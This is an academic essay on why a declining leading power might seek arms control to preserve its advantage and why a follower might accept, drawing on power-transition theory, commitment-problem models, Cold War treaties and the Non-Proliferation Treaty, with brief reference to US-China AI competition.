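# Arms control as a declining leader's way to lock in its advantage

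## The argument and the theories it draws on

Arms control is agreed restraint between rivals. *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen and Wirtz 2009) defines it broadly as any agreement in which states accept rules on some part of their armed strength, including the type, location and readiness of weapons as well as their number. Disarmament is narrower because its advocates seek fewer weapons as an end in itself. An arms control agreement can leave arsenals at their present size, or even let some grow if that makes war less likely.

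A state that leads in some form of power, and expects its lead to shrink, may prefer an agreed limit now to a race that it will slowly lose. The state behind may accept that limit because a pause in the leader's building gives it time to grow richer, train engineers and learn what the leader already knows. Arms control talks can therefore reflect each side's self-interest, though commentators tend to take them as a sign that two rivals are learning to cooperate.

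These two halves don't obviously fit together. It isn't clear why the follower would sign a limit that preserves the leader's advantage, or why the leader would sign one that lets the follower catch up.

People now ask this question about AI because American companies build the most capable models, Chinese companies are behind, and nobody is sure the gap will last. If the argument holds, the United States has a reason to propose limits while it is still ahead, and China may have a reason to accept them.

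### Leaders, followers and kinds of limit

The *leader* is the side ahead in the capability that a limit would cover, and the *follower* is the side behind. By 1963 the United States had carried out 259 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 126, according to the Australian scholar Bull (1963) in *Bombs and Balances*, so the United States was the leader in nuclear testing and the Soviet Union the follower. A country can lead in one capability and follow in another. Western governments of the time believed that the Soviet bloc was well ahead of them in conventional forces.

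A *declining leader* is one that expects its relative lead to shrink, even if it is getting stronger. For example, if the leader has 100 units of some capability and adds 3 percent a year, while the follower has 50 and adds 8 percent, the follower catches up in a little under fifteen years. By then, the leader's own capability has grown by about half.

Whether the lead is shrinking also depends on how it is measured. If the follower starts at 20 units instead of 50, with the same growth rates, the gap in units widens for more than a decade, although the leader-to-follower ratio falls every year. Two officials could therefore look at the same figures and disagree about whether their country is in decline, because one measures the gap and the other the ratio.

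A government acts on the decline it expects, which may never arrive. O'Neill (2008) recalls in *Remembering Hedley* that some influential Westerners in the 1950s feared the Soviet Union would outclass the United States in missiles unless Washington rearmed much faster. The "missile gap" turned out to favour the Americans. A leader that expects to lose ground has a motive to act, but it may build more weapons, as these Westerners wanted, instead of seeking limits.

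The United States under Richard Nixon is one of the clearest examples of a declining leader. By the time he became president in 1969, the Soviet Union had built up its forces. In a note to his adviser Henry Kissinger, quoted in *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), Nixon wrote that the Soviets had "closed the gap" and that the United States had to see "that the gap is not widened on the other side". He wanted talks, as well as new weapons programmes to bargain with.

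The limits come in two main forms. A *freeze* stops both sides at their present levels, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile launchers in 1972. A *ratio limit* fixes each side's strength as a proportion of the other's. The naval treaty of 1922, for example, allowed Japan six tons of battleship for every ten American. *Lock-in* is the use of such an agreement to keep an advantage that would otherwise erode. When three nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963, they had already done a great deal of testing and the states behind them had not. A freeze does not always lock in a declining leader's advantage, because it favours whoever is ahead in the thing it covers. In 1972, the Soviet Union had more launchers.

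### Why the puzzle is a real one

In the first example above, the leader begins with twice the follower's strength. If both sides keep building, the ratio after *t* years is 2 × (1.03/1.08)^*t*, which reaches 1 in the fifteenth year. Under a ratio limit, it stays at 2. At every date, the leader's relative gain from the limit equals the follower's relative loss.

If both governments believe the same forecast and care only about the ratio, there are no terms that both would prefer to racing. A different ratio, such as 1.5, wouldn't change this. It would suit the follower better at the start and the leader better later on, but each side's gain would still be the other's loss.

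An agreement is therefore possible only if at least one of those assumptions is false. The two governments might expect different futures, or one might weigh the near future more heavily than the other. They might want something besides relative strength, such as lower spending or a smaller chance of war. Or the agreement might limit one capability while another, which the follower cares about more, keeps growing. Scholars of power transitions have focused most on what governments expect, while the founders of arms control theory focused most on what rivals want besides relative strength.

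### Power-transition theory

A power transition is the period in which a rising state nears or overtakes the dominant one. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out the theory in *World Politics* (1958), and he and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). Organski thought that a state's power comes mostly from its population, its economic productivity and its government's ability to draw on both. Countries industrialise at different times, so they rise at different times and their ranking changes. In their tests, Organski and Kugler measured power by gross national product and counted two states as roughly equal once the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger one's output.

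Organski thought that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace, whereas many earlier writers had believed that an even balance does. While the dominant state is far ahead, a challenger cannot hope to win and the dominant state has no need to fight. The danger comes near parity, when a challenger can believe that it would win. Organski and Kugler looked at the strongest powers from the late nineteenth century onwards and found major wars between them only in periods when one was overtaking another. Overtaking therefore seemed necessary for such a war, but it was clearly not sufficient, because only about half of those periods ended in war.

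The other factor is *dissatisfaction*. In Organski's account, the dominant state and its friends have arranged the rules of trade, territory and diplomacy to suit themselves, and a country that rises late finds the benefits already shared out. A challenger is dissatisfied if it wants to change those rules rather than just do well under them. On this view, the United States overtook Britain without a war between them because Americans, unlike Germans, could live with most of what the British had built. The idea is plausible, but dissatisfaction is much harder to measure than national output, and it is tempting to infer it from the war it is supposed to explain.

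Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), gave more attention to the leading state. He argued that its costs of keeping order rise and its techniques spread to its rivals. It must then find new resources, cut its commitments or fight a preventive war, one it starts now because it expects a worse balance later. This is closer to how the declining leader sees its own position, and a negotiated limit could count as one of Gilpin's ways of cutting commitments.

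These writers studied growth and war, however, and said little about arms control. They measured national output, which a treaty on battleships or missiles does not limit. This matters for the whole argument because the leader can hold the ratio of weapons steady for ten years while the economic balance keeps shifting, leaving the follower able to build faster than it could have at the start. That is a weakness of lock-in for the leader, and it may be the follower's best reason to sign.

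### What arms control is for

The founding texts of arms control theory date from around 1960. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave arms control three aims, which Larsen and Wirtz list as making war less likely, lowering the political and economic costs of preparing for it, and limiting its scope and violence if it comes. *The Future of Arms Control*, a paper of the same year, puts the underlying idea in terms of game theory, describing military preparations, and even war itself, as "nonzero-sum-game activities". In a zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, but two nuclear powers both lose if they blunder into war and both save money if they can safely build less. These shared interests are the "something besides relative strength" needed to solve the puzzle.

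Schelling and Halperin do not support the leader's half of the argument, though. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, points out that they recommended modest measures to make deterrence safer rather than schemes to preserve American nuclear advantages. They thought the risk of war depended less on which side had more weapons than on technical features of the forces, above all whether each side's weapons could survive a first strike and hit back. If they were right, a declining leader has less to fear from its decline than it supposes, and less reason to lock in its advantage. Gallagher contrasts their logic with a later one, which she calls "Arms Control for American Advantage" and associates with the Reagan administration.

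Hedley Bull shared most of Schelling and Halperin's aims but asked whose interests the agreements served. Cameron quotes a 1976 article in which Bull observed that the superpower treaties of the 1960s and early 1970s served a joint interest in maintaining "the existing distribution of power". Bull meant this as a criticism. As Gallagher recounts, he accused the superpowers of prolonging a status quo that made them more secure at other states' expense, and he wanted arms control to make the distribution of power more equal. He also thought that states that found the terms grossly unfair would evade the rules, or overturn them when they could.

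Bull saw this pattern as early as 1963, in an article that took up China and France's complaint that the test ban was an attempt by the established nuclear powers to consolidate their superiority. The ban on atmospheric tests came only after the Americans, Soviets and British had finished hundreds of them, and just as challengers were about to begin. Charles de Gaulle had proposed starting instead with missiles and bombers, where France was weakest and the superpowers were furthest ahead. Bull also noted that a majority of the parties could amend the treaty, but only if that majority included all three original sponsors. He thought that China and France were "undoubtedly correct" to see a challenge to their nuclear ambitions.

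The test ban is a clear example of lock-in, but it is an odd fit for the argument. The followers who stood to lose most took no part in the negotiations, and neither China nor France signed. Bull described several leaders blocking the states behind them, which is easier to explain than one leader persuading its main rival to accept second place. The ban involved some of the latter too. According to Cameron, US defense secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the ban could increase American superiority because the United States was better at the underground testing the treaty still allowed. McNamara was trying to win votes from senators who feared the treaty would weaken the country, so his testimony is better evidence of what they wanted to hear than of why the administration had negotiated.

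The historian John Maurer comes closest to connecting the two literatures. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), he matches three purposes of arms control to three beliefs about what causes war. People who blame the arms industry and the ways of thinking around it want *disarmament*. People who blame weapons that reward striking first want *stability*, which was Schelling and Halperin's goal. People who blame particular states want *advantage*: limits that hold back those states and keep the balance in favour of states content with the present order. Maurer cites power-transition theory as one source of the third belief, because it gives a reason to see rising states as dangerous. He adds that governments usually pursue several of these purposes at once, partly because their own officials disagree.

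Maurer's concept of advantage is broader than lock-in. It also covers states that use an agreement to postpone competition until circumstances are more favourable, and that expect to discard it then. Such a state expects its position to improve, while a declining leader expects its own to worsen and so should want the limit to last. If a government insists on an easy exit, that is some evidence that it doesn't see itself as a declining leader, or at least that it hopes to recover.

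Maurer reports that some critics say negotiators never really shift the military balance and only ratify the existing one. That may be so, but it barely weakens the argument about decline, because a declining leader would want a lasting record of today's balance.

The argument combines several theories. Organski, Kugler and Gilpin explain why a leader might foresee decline and fear it, Schelling and Halperin explain how enemies can both gain from limiting arms, and Bull and Maurer describe agreements that serve the strong. None of them proved that a declining leader will seek limits or that a follower will accept them, and they contradict one another on some points, such as how much the ratio of forces matters.

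Maurer draws on other scholars for four reasons a state might sign an agreement that puts it at a disadvantage. The other side might trick it. Its leader might be weak at home and need the credit for a deal. The two sides might each gain an advantage in a different place, as when Japan accepted the smaller fleet in 1922 and the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Or they might judge the long-term effects differently, each expecting to gain the advantage.

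The last answer best fits a declining leader and a patient follower, but it is hard to confirm from outside, because a follower might well ask for the same treaty whether it was playing for time or wanted fair rules. Gallagher notes the suspicion that China favours legal limits as a cynical effort "to constrain US power so that it can catch up more quickly", but she thinks the same preference could equally reflect a sincere wish for a more equal order.

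## Why a leader that expects to lose ground might want limits

A leader that expects to lose ground has alternatives to negotiating. It can race harder, start a war, cut off what the follower needs, shed some of its commitments, or build institutions that will outlast its strength. An agreed limit has to be worth more to the leader than these alternatives, and unlike racing or war, it requires the follower's consent.

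### The alternatives and their costs

Racing harder keeps the leader free to act and doesn't require it to trust the follower, but it is expensive and the follower can respond. If the follower's economy is growing faster, extra spending may only postpone the day it catches up. Some officials conclude that neither side can win. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010), a comparison of two long arms races, quotes Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the nuclear talks of 1969 to 1972, who thought that "the most likely outcome of the strategic technology race was stalemate". A leader that expects stalemate can save money by agreeing to stop racing.

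A declining leader's most drastic choice is preventive war. Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), distinguished it from pre-emption, which is an attack on an enemy that seems about to strike. A preventive attacker may face no immediate threat. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin when the strongest military power becomes convinced that its decline will be steep and unavoidable.

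War looks less common if one starts from cases of decline rather than from wars. In the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* (2011), the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by economic output and stayed down for at least five years. War broke out close to the change of rank in only one to four of them, well below the rate of about one in two that Organski and Kugler found. One reason may be that MacDonald and Parent counted any loss of rank among the great powers, while Organski and Kugler looked only at the very strongest.

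In eleven to fifteen of the eighteen cases, the declining state chose *retrenchment*, cutting its commitments to fit its reduced means. Over a five-year period, declining powers raised military spending by an average of 2.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the others. Six of the fifteen states that retrenched later recovered their rank. None of the other three did, though three cases is a small sample. A leader that retrenches also gives up influence somewhere, and retrenching does not slow the follower. An agreed limit can make retrenchment safer, because the leader can then spend less on a weapon without the follower overtaking it.

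The leader can also try to deny the follower the materials, machines or knowledge it needs, as the United States does with its export controls on advanced chips. This doesn't require the follower's agreement. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the Australia Group, a group of countries that restricts exports useful for chemical and biological weapons, has made progress without Russia. But denial works only while the leader and its allies control something the follower can't make or buy elsewhere, and it gives the follower a strong reason to learn to make it.

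The last alternative is to build lasting institutions while the leader is still strong. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied the settlements that followed major wars. He argues that a newly powerful state can dominate the weaker ones, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a durable order. For the last, it accepts some restraint on its own power, and in return the weaker states join institutions that they will find hard to leave. The United States did this after 1945 with NATO, the United Nations and the Bretton Woods economic institutions. Ikenberry thinks that the wider the gap in power, the more the leader can offer and the more the others want protection from it. A leader that expects the gap to narrow therefore has a reason to act early.

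Ikenberry also raises the difficulty, common to any form of lock-in, that weaker states that expect the leader to decline might do better to wait for a better deal. He answers that joining protects them from domination or abandonment in the meantime. Randall Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that such institutions really limit a dominant state's power, and if he is right, the weaker states get little in return for joining. Ikenberry's argument also fits allies better than rivals. He thinks democracies are better at binding themselves to one another, and the 1945 order that he finds so durable joined industrial democracies, while the Soviet Union, the main rival, stayed outside it.

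A negotiated limit looks best to a leader when racing does it more harm than good, war would be ruinous, the follower can get around an export ban, and the leader isn't willing to give up the contest.

### Why a promise of restraint isn't enough

Even if the follower doesn't want war, the leader has reason to worry about what the follower will do once it is stronger. A *commitment problem* arises when a deal fails because one side can't credibly promise to keep it after its position improves. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) used this idea to explain preventive war, and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalised it. Both start from the fact that war destroys things, so there should always be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting.

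Suppose two rivals are dividing something worth 100 a year, such as the revenue of a disputed region. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the remaining 80. The follower has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 60 percent chance from next year on. If they fight now, the leader would get an average of 56 a year (70 percent of 80) and the follower 24. Both would be better off with a permanent split that gave, say, 65 to the leader and 35 to the follower.

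Next year, the follower could expect 48 a year from a war, so it would no longer settle for 35. The leader can foresee that if it waits, it will end up with at most 52 a year, less than the 56 it can expect by fighting now. The follower could offer the leader the whole 100 this year to keep the peace, but that would make up for the permanent loss only if the leader is impatient. With these numbers, the leader does better by fighting if it values next year's income at more than about 92 percent of this year's.

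In Powell's version, a sufficiently patient leader prefers war when *Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *Δ* is the coming rise in the follower's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. The example meets this condition, since the left side is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.2. If the follower's chance rose only to 50 percent, however, the leader could expect 60 a year without fighting and would have no reason to attack.

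As Fearon puts it, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. It doesn't expect the follower to attack it. Nobody in this example is lying or misinformed, and the follower need not be especially greedy. Fearon illustrates this with 1914, when German leaders worried about growing Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war, but Fearon considers such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing", because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there and Austria would have had to put up with it. He thinks this logic made war more likely in combination with other causes, not that it produced the war by itself.

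Rising states don't always exploit their new strength. The Texas National Security Review's *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States* introduces a discussion of work by Joshua Shifrinson, who found that the Soviet Union supported Britain's efforts to remain a great power after 1945 for much longer than scholars had believed. But the United States used the Soviet Union's collapse to make long-term gains in Europe. A declining leader can't be sure which treatment it will get.

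### Limiting the capability instead

Fearon noted that a rising state may have a reason to limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may avoid an attack. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) proved a version of this. In its model, two states bargain over military resources as well as territory, and how they divide those resources now determines each side's chance of winning later. Under those assumptions, the states always reach a peaceful settlement, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been.

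A limit can work even if the follower still gains some ground. In the example above, the leader would attack if the follower's chance of winning were about to jump from 30 to 60 percent, but not if an agreement kept it from rising above 50 percent. Chadefaux gives a historical case in which the follower in effect adopted a ratio limit without a treaty. The duc de Choiseul, an eighteenth-century French minister, kept France's navy at about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack.

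The follower could break a promise to limit its weapons, but the leader may be able to see work at a shipyard or missile site, and the follower stays relatively weak until the weapons are built. A promise of good behaviour gives no such warning, because the follower is already strong by the time it has a reason to break it.

Chadefaux lists several conditions under which bargaining over power can fail:

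- The follower's strength may come from something it values for its own sake. China, he suggests, might not be willing to slow its economic growth simply to reassure its neighbours.
- Some capabilities don't come in small units. A state's first nuclear weapon may change its position all at once, so the two sides can't settle on half of that change.
- Military skill, experience and knowledge are hard to hand over or give up, although Chadefaux thinks that limits on material forces can usually compensate.
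- A follower that weakens itself to satisfy the leader also becomes weaker against its other neighbours.
- A new government may abandon the schedule that the old one accepted.

In Chadefaux's model, the follower accepts a limit because the leader might otherwise attack. But Powell's inequality implies that if war would destroy at least half the prize, no shift in the odds of winning can make a preventive war worthwhile. The threat of such a war is therefore weak between two states with large nuclear arsenals, and the follower has less reason to accept a limit to avoid it. The leader still faces a worse peace later and may still want a limit, but it has to offer the follower something other than safety from attack.

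Powell describes another motive for war that a limit could weaken. A state may attack because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. An agreement that lets both sides deter each other with smaller forces lowers the cost of deterrence.

### Choosing what to limit

The leader may also care more about which weapons an agreement covers than about the overall balance. *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes how American governments used negotiations to restrict Soviet strengths while leaving their own unrestricted. One of its examples is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range but left both countries free to build missiles for aircraft and ships. Maurer argues that geography, alliances and military organisation gave the United States the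 advantage in the air and at sea.

Because the United States had a head start in nuclear weapons, a freeze at almost any date in the early Cold War would have preserved its lead. Soviet leaders saw this and refused, and Maurer judges that the American proposals were "simply too transparent". Partly because of this failure, later agreements set limits that looked more equal. An equal limit on the number of missiles still preserves the advantage of the country whose missiles are more accurate, because the other country can't compensate by building more.

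Maurer drew advice from this history in *Arms Control Among Rivals* (2021). He wants the United States to avoid limits on technologies where it has a decisive advantage, seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and let rivals have an advantage in weapons it doesn't want to build. He also says it should compete vigorously, because only a strong defence programme will persuade rivals to negotiate.

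Maurer's first rule is in some tension with the case for locking in a lead. He allows that limits on a decisive advantage may become more desirable as rivals catch up. But by then the leader has less of an advantage to preserve, and the follower may expect better terms if it waits. A freeze would preserve more of the lead if the leader offered it earlier, when it is least inclined to do so.

The INF Treaty isn't good evidence about declining leaders either, because in 1987 the Soviet Union was the one struggling to keep up. Governments can evidently use arms control to gain an advantage when their prospects are improving, so a treaty that favours its sponsor doesn't show that the sponsor feared decline.

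### What the leader has to believe

A leader that wants a limit to protect its position must expect to lose ground without one. If that expectation is wrong, the leader gives up a lead that would have lasted or grown. The Americans who feared a missile gap in the 1950s would have made this mistake if they had offered to freeze missile numbers. A leader that is unsure whether it will lose ground may still accept a limit as insurance, giving up the chance of a larger lead to avoid losing the one it has.

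The limit also has to stop the activity that is causing the leader's decline. If the follower is gaining because it builds more ships each year, a limit on shipbuilding helps. If it is gaining through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's knowledge through publication, copying or theft, a halt in building does not address the cause. It may even make the decline worse, because the leader stops advancing while the follower keeps learning. A freeze at each side's own level, or a ratio, preserves the gap in whatever the limit covers, but a common ceiling at the leader's present level lets the follower catch up.

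Enforcement is a separate problem, because the leader must detect a *breakout* in time to respond. In a breakout, the follower leaves the agreement or secretly violates it to gain a lead. Inspections help, but Egel and Vaynman explain that inspectors checking for banned weapons may also learn about other forces on a base, or how to attack it. So two governments can want the same limit but find no inspection system that both will accept. If the leader signs anyway and the follower cheats, the agreement speeds up the leader's decline.

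Arms limits can be useful even if compliance is imperfect. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, but neither side abandoned the treaty over it. A leader can tolerate more cheating when its lead is wide than when it has almost gone. This is a practical reason to negotiate early, though Maurer's first rule would discourage doing so.

Finally, a leader will want limits only if it does not expect a decisive win soon. If it is about to reach a position from which the follower can never recover, a limit would make it give up that position, so it does better to race a little longer. But the follower can make the same forecast, and the prospect of a large and sudden loss gives it a motive to attack before it is too late. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI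 far more capable than people, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops it. That risk could give even a confident leader a reason to negotiate.

### Other reasons to sign

This reasoning depends on governments caring a good deal about the distant future. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), David Edelstein argues that they often don't. He says leaders tend to put off dealing with long-term threats, especially when they are uncertain about them, and prefer the benefits of cooperating now. In a short account of the book, Edelstein (2017) describes Britain's choice in the 1920s between restraining Germany at once and leaving the problem until later. The British government was preoccupied with its immediate economic troubles, and the two countries cooperated more than one might have expected.

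Fearon and Powell's models allow for an impatient leader that doesn't fight a preventive war because the benefits would arrive too late to interest it. The same impatience gives it little interest in locking in its advantage. If such a leader signs an agreement, it probably wants savings or calm this year, and it may accept terms that help the follower. Edelstein thinks declining states may later regret having given rising ones time to become real threats. In the Modern War Institute's *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, Albert Wolf criticises Edelstein's theory for not explaining how to measure a leader's time horizon. Without a measure, it is easy to infer short-sightedness from a cooperative policy alone.

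Jane Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, starts from domestic politics. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including terms that winners imposed on losers, and argues that there aren't more because rivals usually have settled views of each other. If a government is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat, it won't sign. A new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest in the rival country can make the government less sure. It may still think cheating is more likely than not, but an agreement with intrusive inspections could now be worth the risk. Vaynman calls this pathway *risking*. In the other pathway, *hedging*, states that used to rely on informal restraint become less certain of each other and write down their understanding, with lighter monitoring.

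Neither requires a change in the balance of power. In late 1986, Soviet advisers were studying how far a scandal and an election defeat had weakened President Reagan. In September 1987, American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped produce the INF Treaty. In her doctoral dissertation, also titled *Enemies in Agreement*, she tested the idea on agreements from 1816 to 2007 and found that domestic volatility made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. This is good evidence about when rivals reach agreements, but it is less helpful for explaining what each side hopes to gain from the terms. A declining leader might still have wanted a limit for years and obtained it only when the rival's domestic politics changed.

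The simplest rival explanation follows from Schelling and Halperin's aims: leaders sign because they fear war or want to spend less. Neither motive depends on expecting decline. Egel and Vaynman note that states have signed agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. But *To Arms Control or Not* gives some reason to doubt that either cost or the search for advantage is enough to bring rivals to negotiate. Britain and France carried on a burdensome naval competition in the nineteenth century without any arms diplomacy, while the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for decades. Of the three explanations the study tested, the only one that accounted for much of the difference was how closely each arms race was tied to the rivals' wider diplomatic relationship. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a motive for limits may not lead to talks if the two governments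 aren't already discussing the rest of their quarrel.

### Telling the motives apart

The terms of a treaty often fit several of these explanations at once. In the case of the INF Treaty, Maurer can point to the missiles it left out and Vaynman to the political doubts that preceded it, and both governments also had an obvious interest in avoiding nuclear war. Public statements, such as McNamara's testimony on the test ban, are a poor guide to motive. Private forecasts from before the first offer are better evidence. If lock-in was the motive, they should show officials predicting that their lead would shrink and discussing a limit as a way to prevent that.

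The scope of the leader's offers is also evidence of its motive. A government that fears war or wants to save money should be willing to limit some weapons in which its lead is growing, if they are dangerous or expensive. One that wants to preserve an advantage should try to keep those weapons out of the agreement and seek long-lasting limits on the weapons in which it is losing ground. If Vaynman is right, offers that had failed for years should succeed soon after political upheaval in one of the two countries, even though forecasts of the balance have not changed. If Edelstein is right, leaders should know about the long-term threat but sign anyway for immediate benefits, without pressing for terms that would protect them later.

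The best test would be a leader whose forecast of its own position changed while the cost and danger of the competition stayed the same. If it lost interest in a limit after learning that its lead was safe, it had probably wanted to lock in its advantage. If it kept negotiating, it was more likely motivated by fear of war or the wish to save money.

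## Why the side behind might accept, and when both gain

The side behind would prefer parity to a treaty that keeps it in second place, but parity may not be available. That side has to compare the proposed limit with the arms race that would otherwise follow, including what the race would cost and how it might end.

Maurer's explanations for why states sign disadvantageous agreements included trickery and a weak government's need for a success. A follower that understands the terms and feels secure at home could still have one of four reasons to sign:

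- It expects to fall further behind.
- It can catch up in something that the limit leaves free.
- The leader pays it.
- It fears the race itself.

### Four reasons to sign

A follower that thinks the leader is pulling away has good reason to want a freeze, because a freeze stops the leader from using its strength to widen the gap. Some Japanese officials saw American shipbuilding this way in 1921. Trachtenberg, a former American defence official, attributes a similar motive to the Soviet Union in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025). He thinks it used agreements to slow American technology in areas where the Soviets lagged. Such a follower disagrees with a declining leader about the future, since the leader believes the follower is gaining. The follower will also lose interest in the limit if it starts to catch up.

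The side behind has to consider more than the number of weapons an offer would destroy. *To Arms Control or Not* gives the example of American proposals from the 1950s and 1960s to scrap ageing bombers on both sides. The United States would have destroyed more aircraft than the Soviet Union and still increased its relative advantage, because it had so many more to begin with.

The second reason to accept is that a limit on one capability can free money and engineers for another. Trachtenberg notes that the greatest Soviet build-up of large counterforce weapons, which can destroy an enemy's missiles, came after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. That is consistent with a follower catching up in another area, although the Soviet Union might have built the same missiles without the treaty.

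Chadefaux interprets the European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, as a bargain over future power between France and West Germany. A common authority supervised both countries' coal and steel, the industries on which their armies depended, and it could fine members that broke the rules. France would get early warning of any German rearmament, while West Germany's economy could keep growing, unlike Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles. West Germany also gained a preferential trading zone as compensation for accepting the limit.

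A leader can offer the follower money, technology, trade or protection in return for accepting limits. The offer works best when it benefits the follower more than it burdens the leader. A promise to defend a small country may require little of a superpower if nobody tests it, while the small country might need a nuclear programme to replace that protection.

Finally, a follower may sign because it fears where the race will lead, even if it expects to gain ground. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, the political scientist Weisiger (2024) thinks it took the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to make the danger of nuclear war feel real. He sees nothing comparable in recent years and expects concern to be harder to generate the longer nuclear weapons go unused. Fear is also awkward to admit because, as Weisiger points out, a government that seems too eager to negotiate invites its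 rival to demand concessions in other disputes.

The side behind may accept arms control because it fears a race with a country other than the leader. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, gives the example of Sweden. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily" but had no desire to do so, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped that an agreement among the great powers would spare his government the choice.

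### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a purchase

Five years later, Sweden had such an agreement to consider. Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other country that joins must give up making or acquiring nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear material.

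In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Article V offers the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excludes research and development costs. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The first two promises gave the non-nuclear states fairly definite benefits, at least on paper, while the third depended more on what the nuclear states did later. Verdier says that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept it, and that this caused trouble at every review conference.

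Verdier models the treaty as a purchase in which the nuclear states buy other countries' right to build the bomb. Suppose two neighbouring rivals are each deciding whether to arm. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, it gains *z* − *c* and the other loses *z*, where *z* measures how intense their rivalry is and *c* is the cost of the weapons. If both arm, neither gains an advantage and each loses *c*. The nuclear states offer a payment *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a sanction *d* for staying out. A country will join and comply if

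*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

If weapons cost 4 and the rivalry is worth only 3, the country needs no inducement. If the rivalry is worth 9, the payment and the sanction must add up to at least 5. Deterring secret cheating requires a further condition.

A treaty that offers every country the same terms is easy to negotiate, but terms generous enough to persuade the most reluctant country would give most of the others far more than they need. Verdier argues that the superpowers therefore used the treaty for countries that were easy to persuade and made separate deals with the rest. Countries including Mexico, Peru and Senegal joined quickly on the treaty's own terms. Norway had American protection through NATO. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there and promised to keep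 its troops in the country. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan received American financial help after the Soviet Union broke up. Israel, India and Pakistan stayed out. Verdier also found that a country's decision to join was statistically related to the burden of complying and the inducements it received.

The South Korean deal combined a payment with a threat, so it is hard to say how willingly the country gave up the plant. Scholars have disagreed about how willingly countries accepted the treaty as a whole. Some describe a grand bargain, in which countries without the bomb agreed not to build it in exchange for technology and a promise of disarmament. Others describe a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed an unequal rule on everyone else. Andrew Coe and Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), argue that the treaty needed both voluntary compliance and coercion.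 Most countries preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied voluntarily. A few would have built the bomb anyway, and the superpowers had to coerce them, which was feasible only because there were so few.

The superpowers also had to work together. Otherwise one might have enforced the treaty while the other took advantage by letting its own clients arm. Coe and Vaynman call this *collusion* because the two reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated to the disadvantage of certain states. They date it to the 1960s. Until well into that decade, each superpower saw advantages in helping selected clients get nuclear weapons, but new nuclear allies proved hard to manage, as France did for the Americans and China for the Soviets. Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply.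 They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies.

Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), doubts that troublesome allies were the main cause. He gives more weight to strategic parity, which left both superpowers vulnerable and anxious to stabilise Europe, and to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said at the time that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would risk a third world war. Nuti's explanation seems at least as plausible, and it suggests that rival leaders are more likely to collude when they share a specific danger.

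Another reviewer, Hal Brands, points out that countries gave up the bomb partly because they expected the great powers to stop others from getting it, so that restraint would not leave them weaker than their peers. The treaty doesn't list this benefit among its promises, but for a country like Sweden it may have been worth more than cheap reactor technology.

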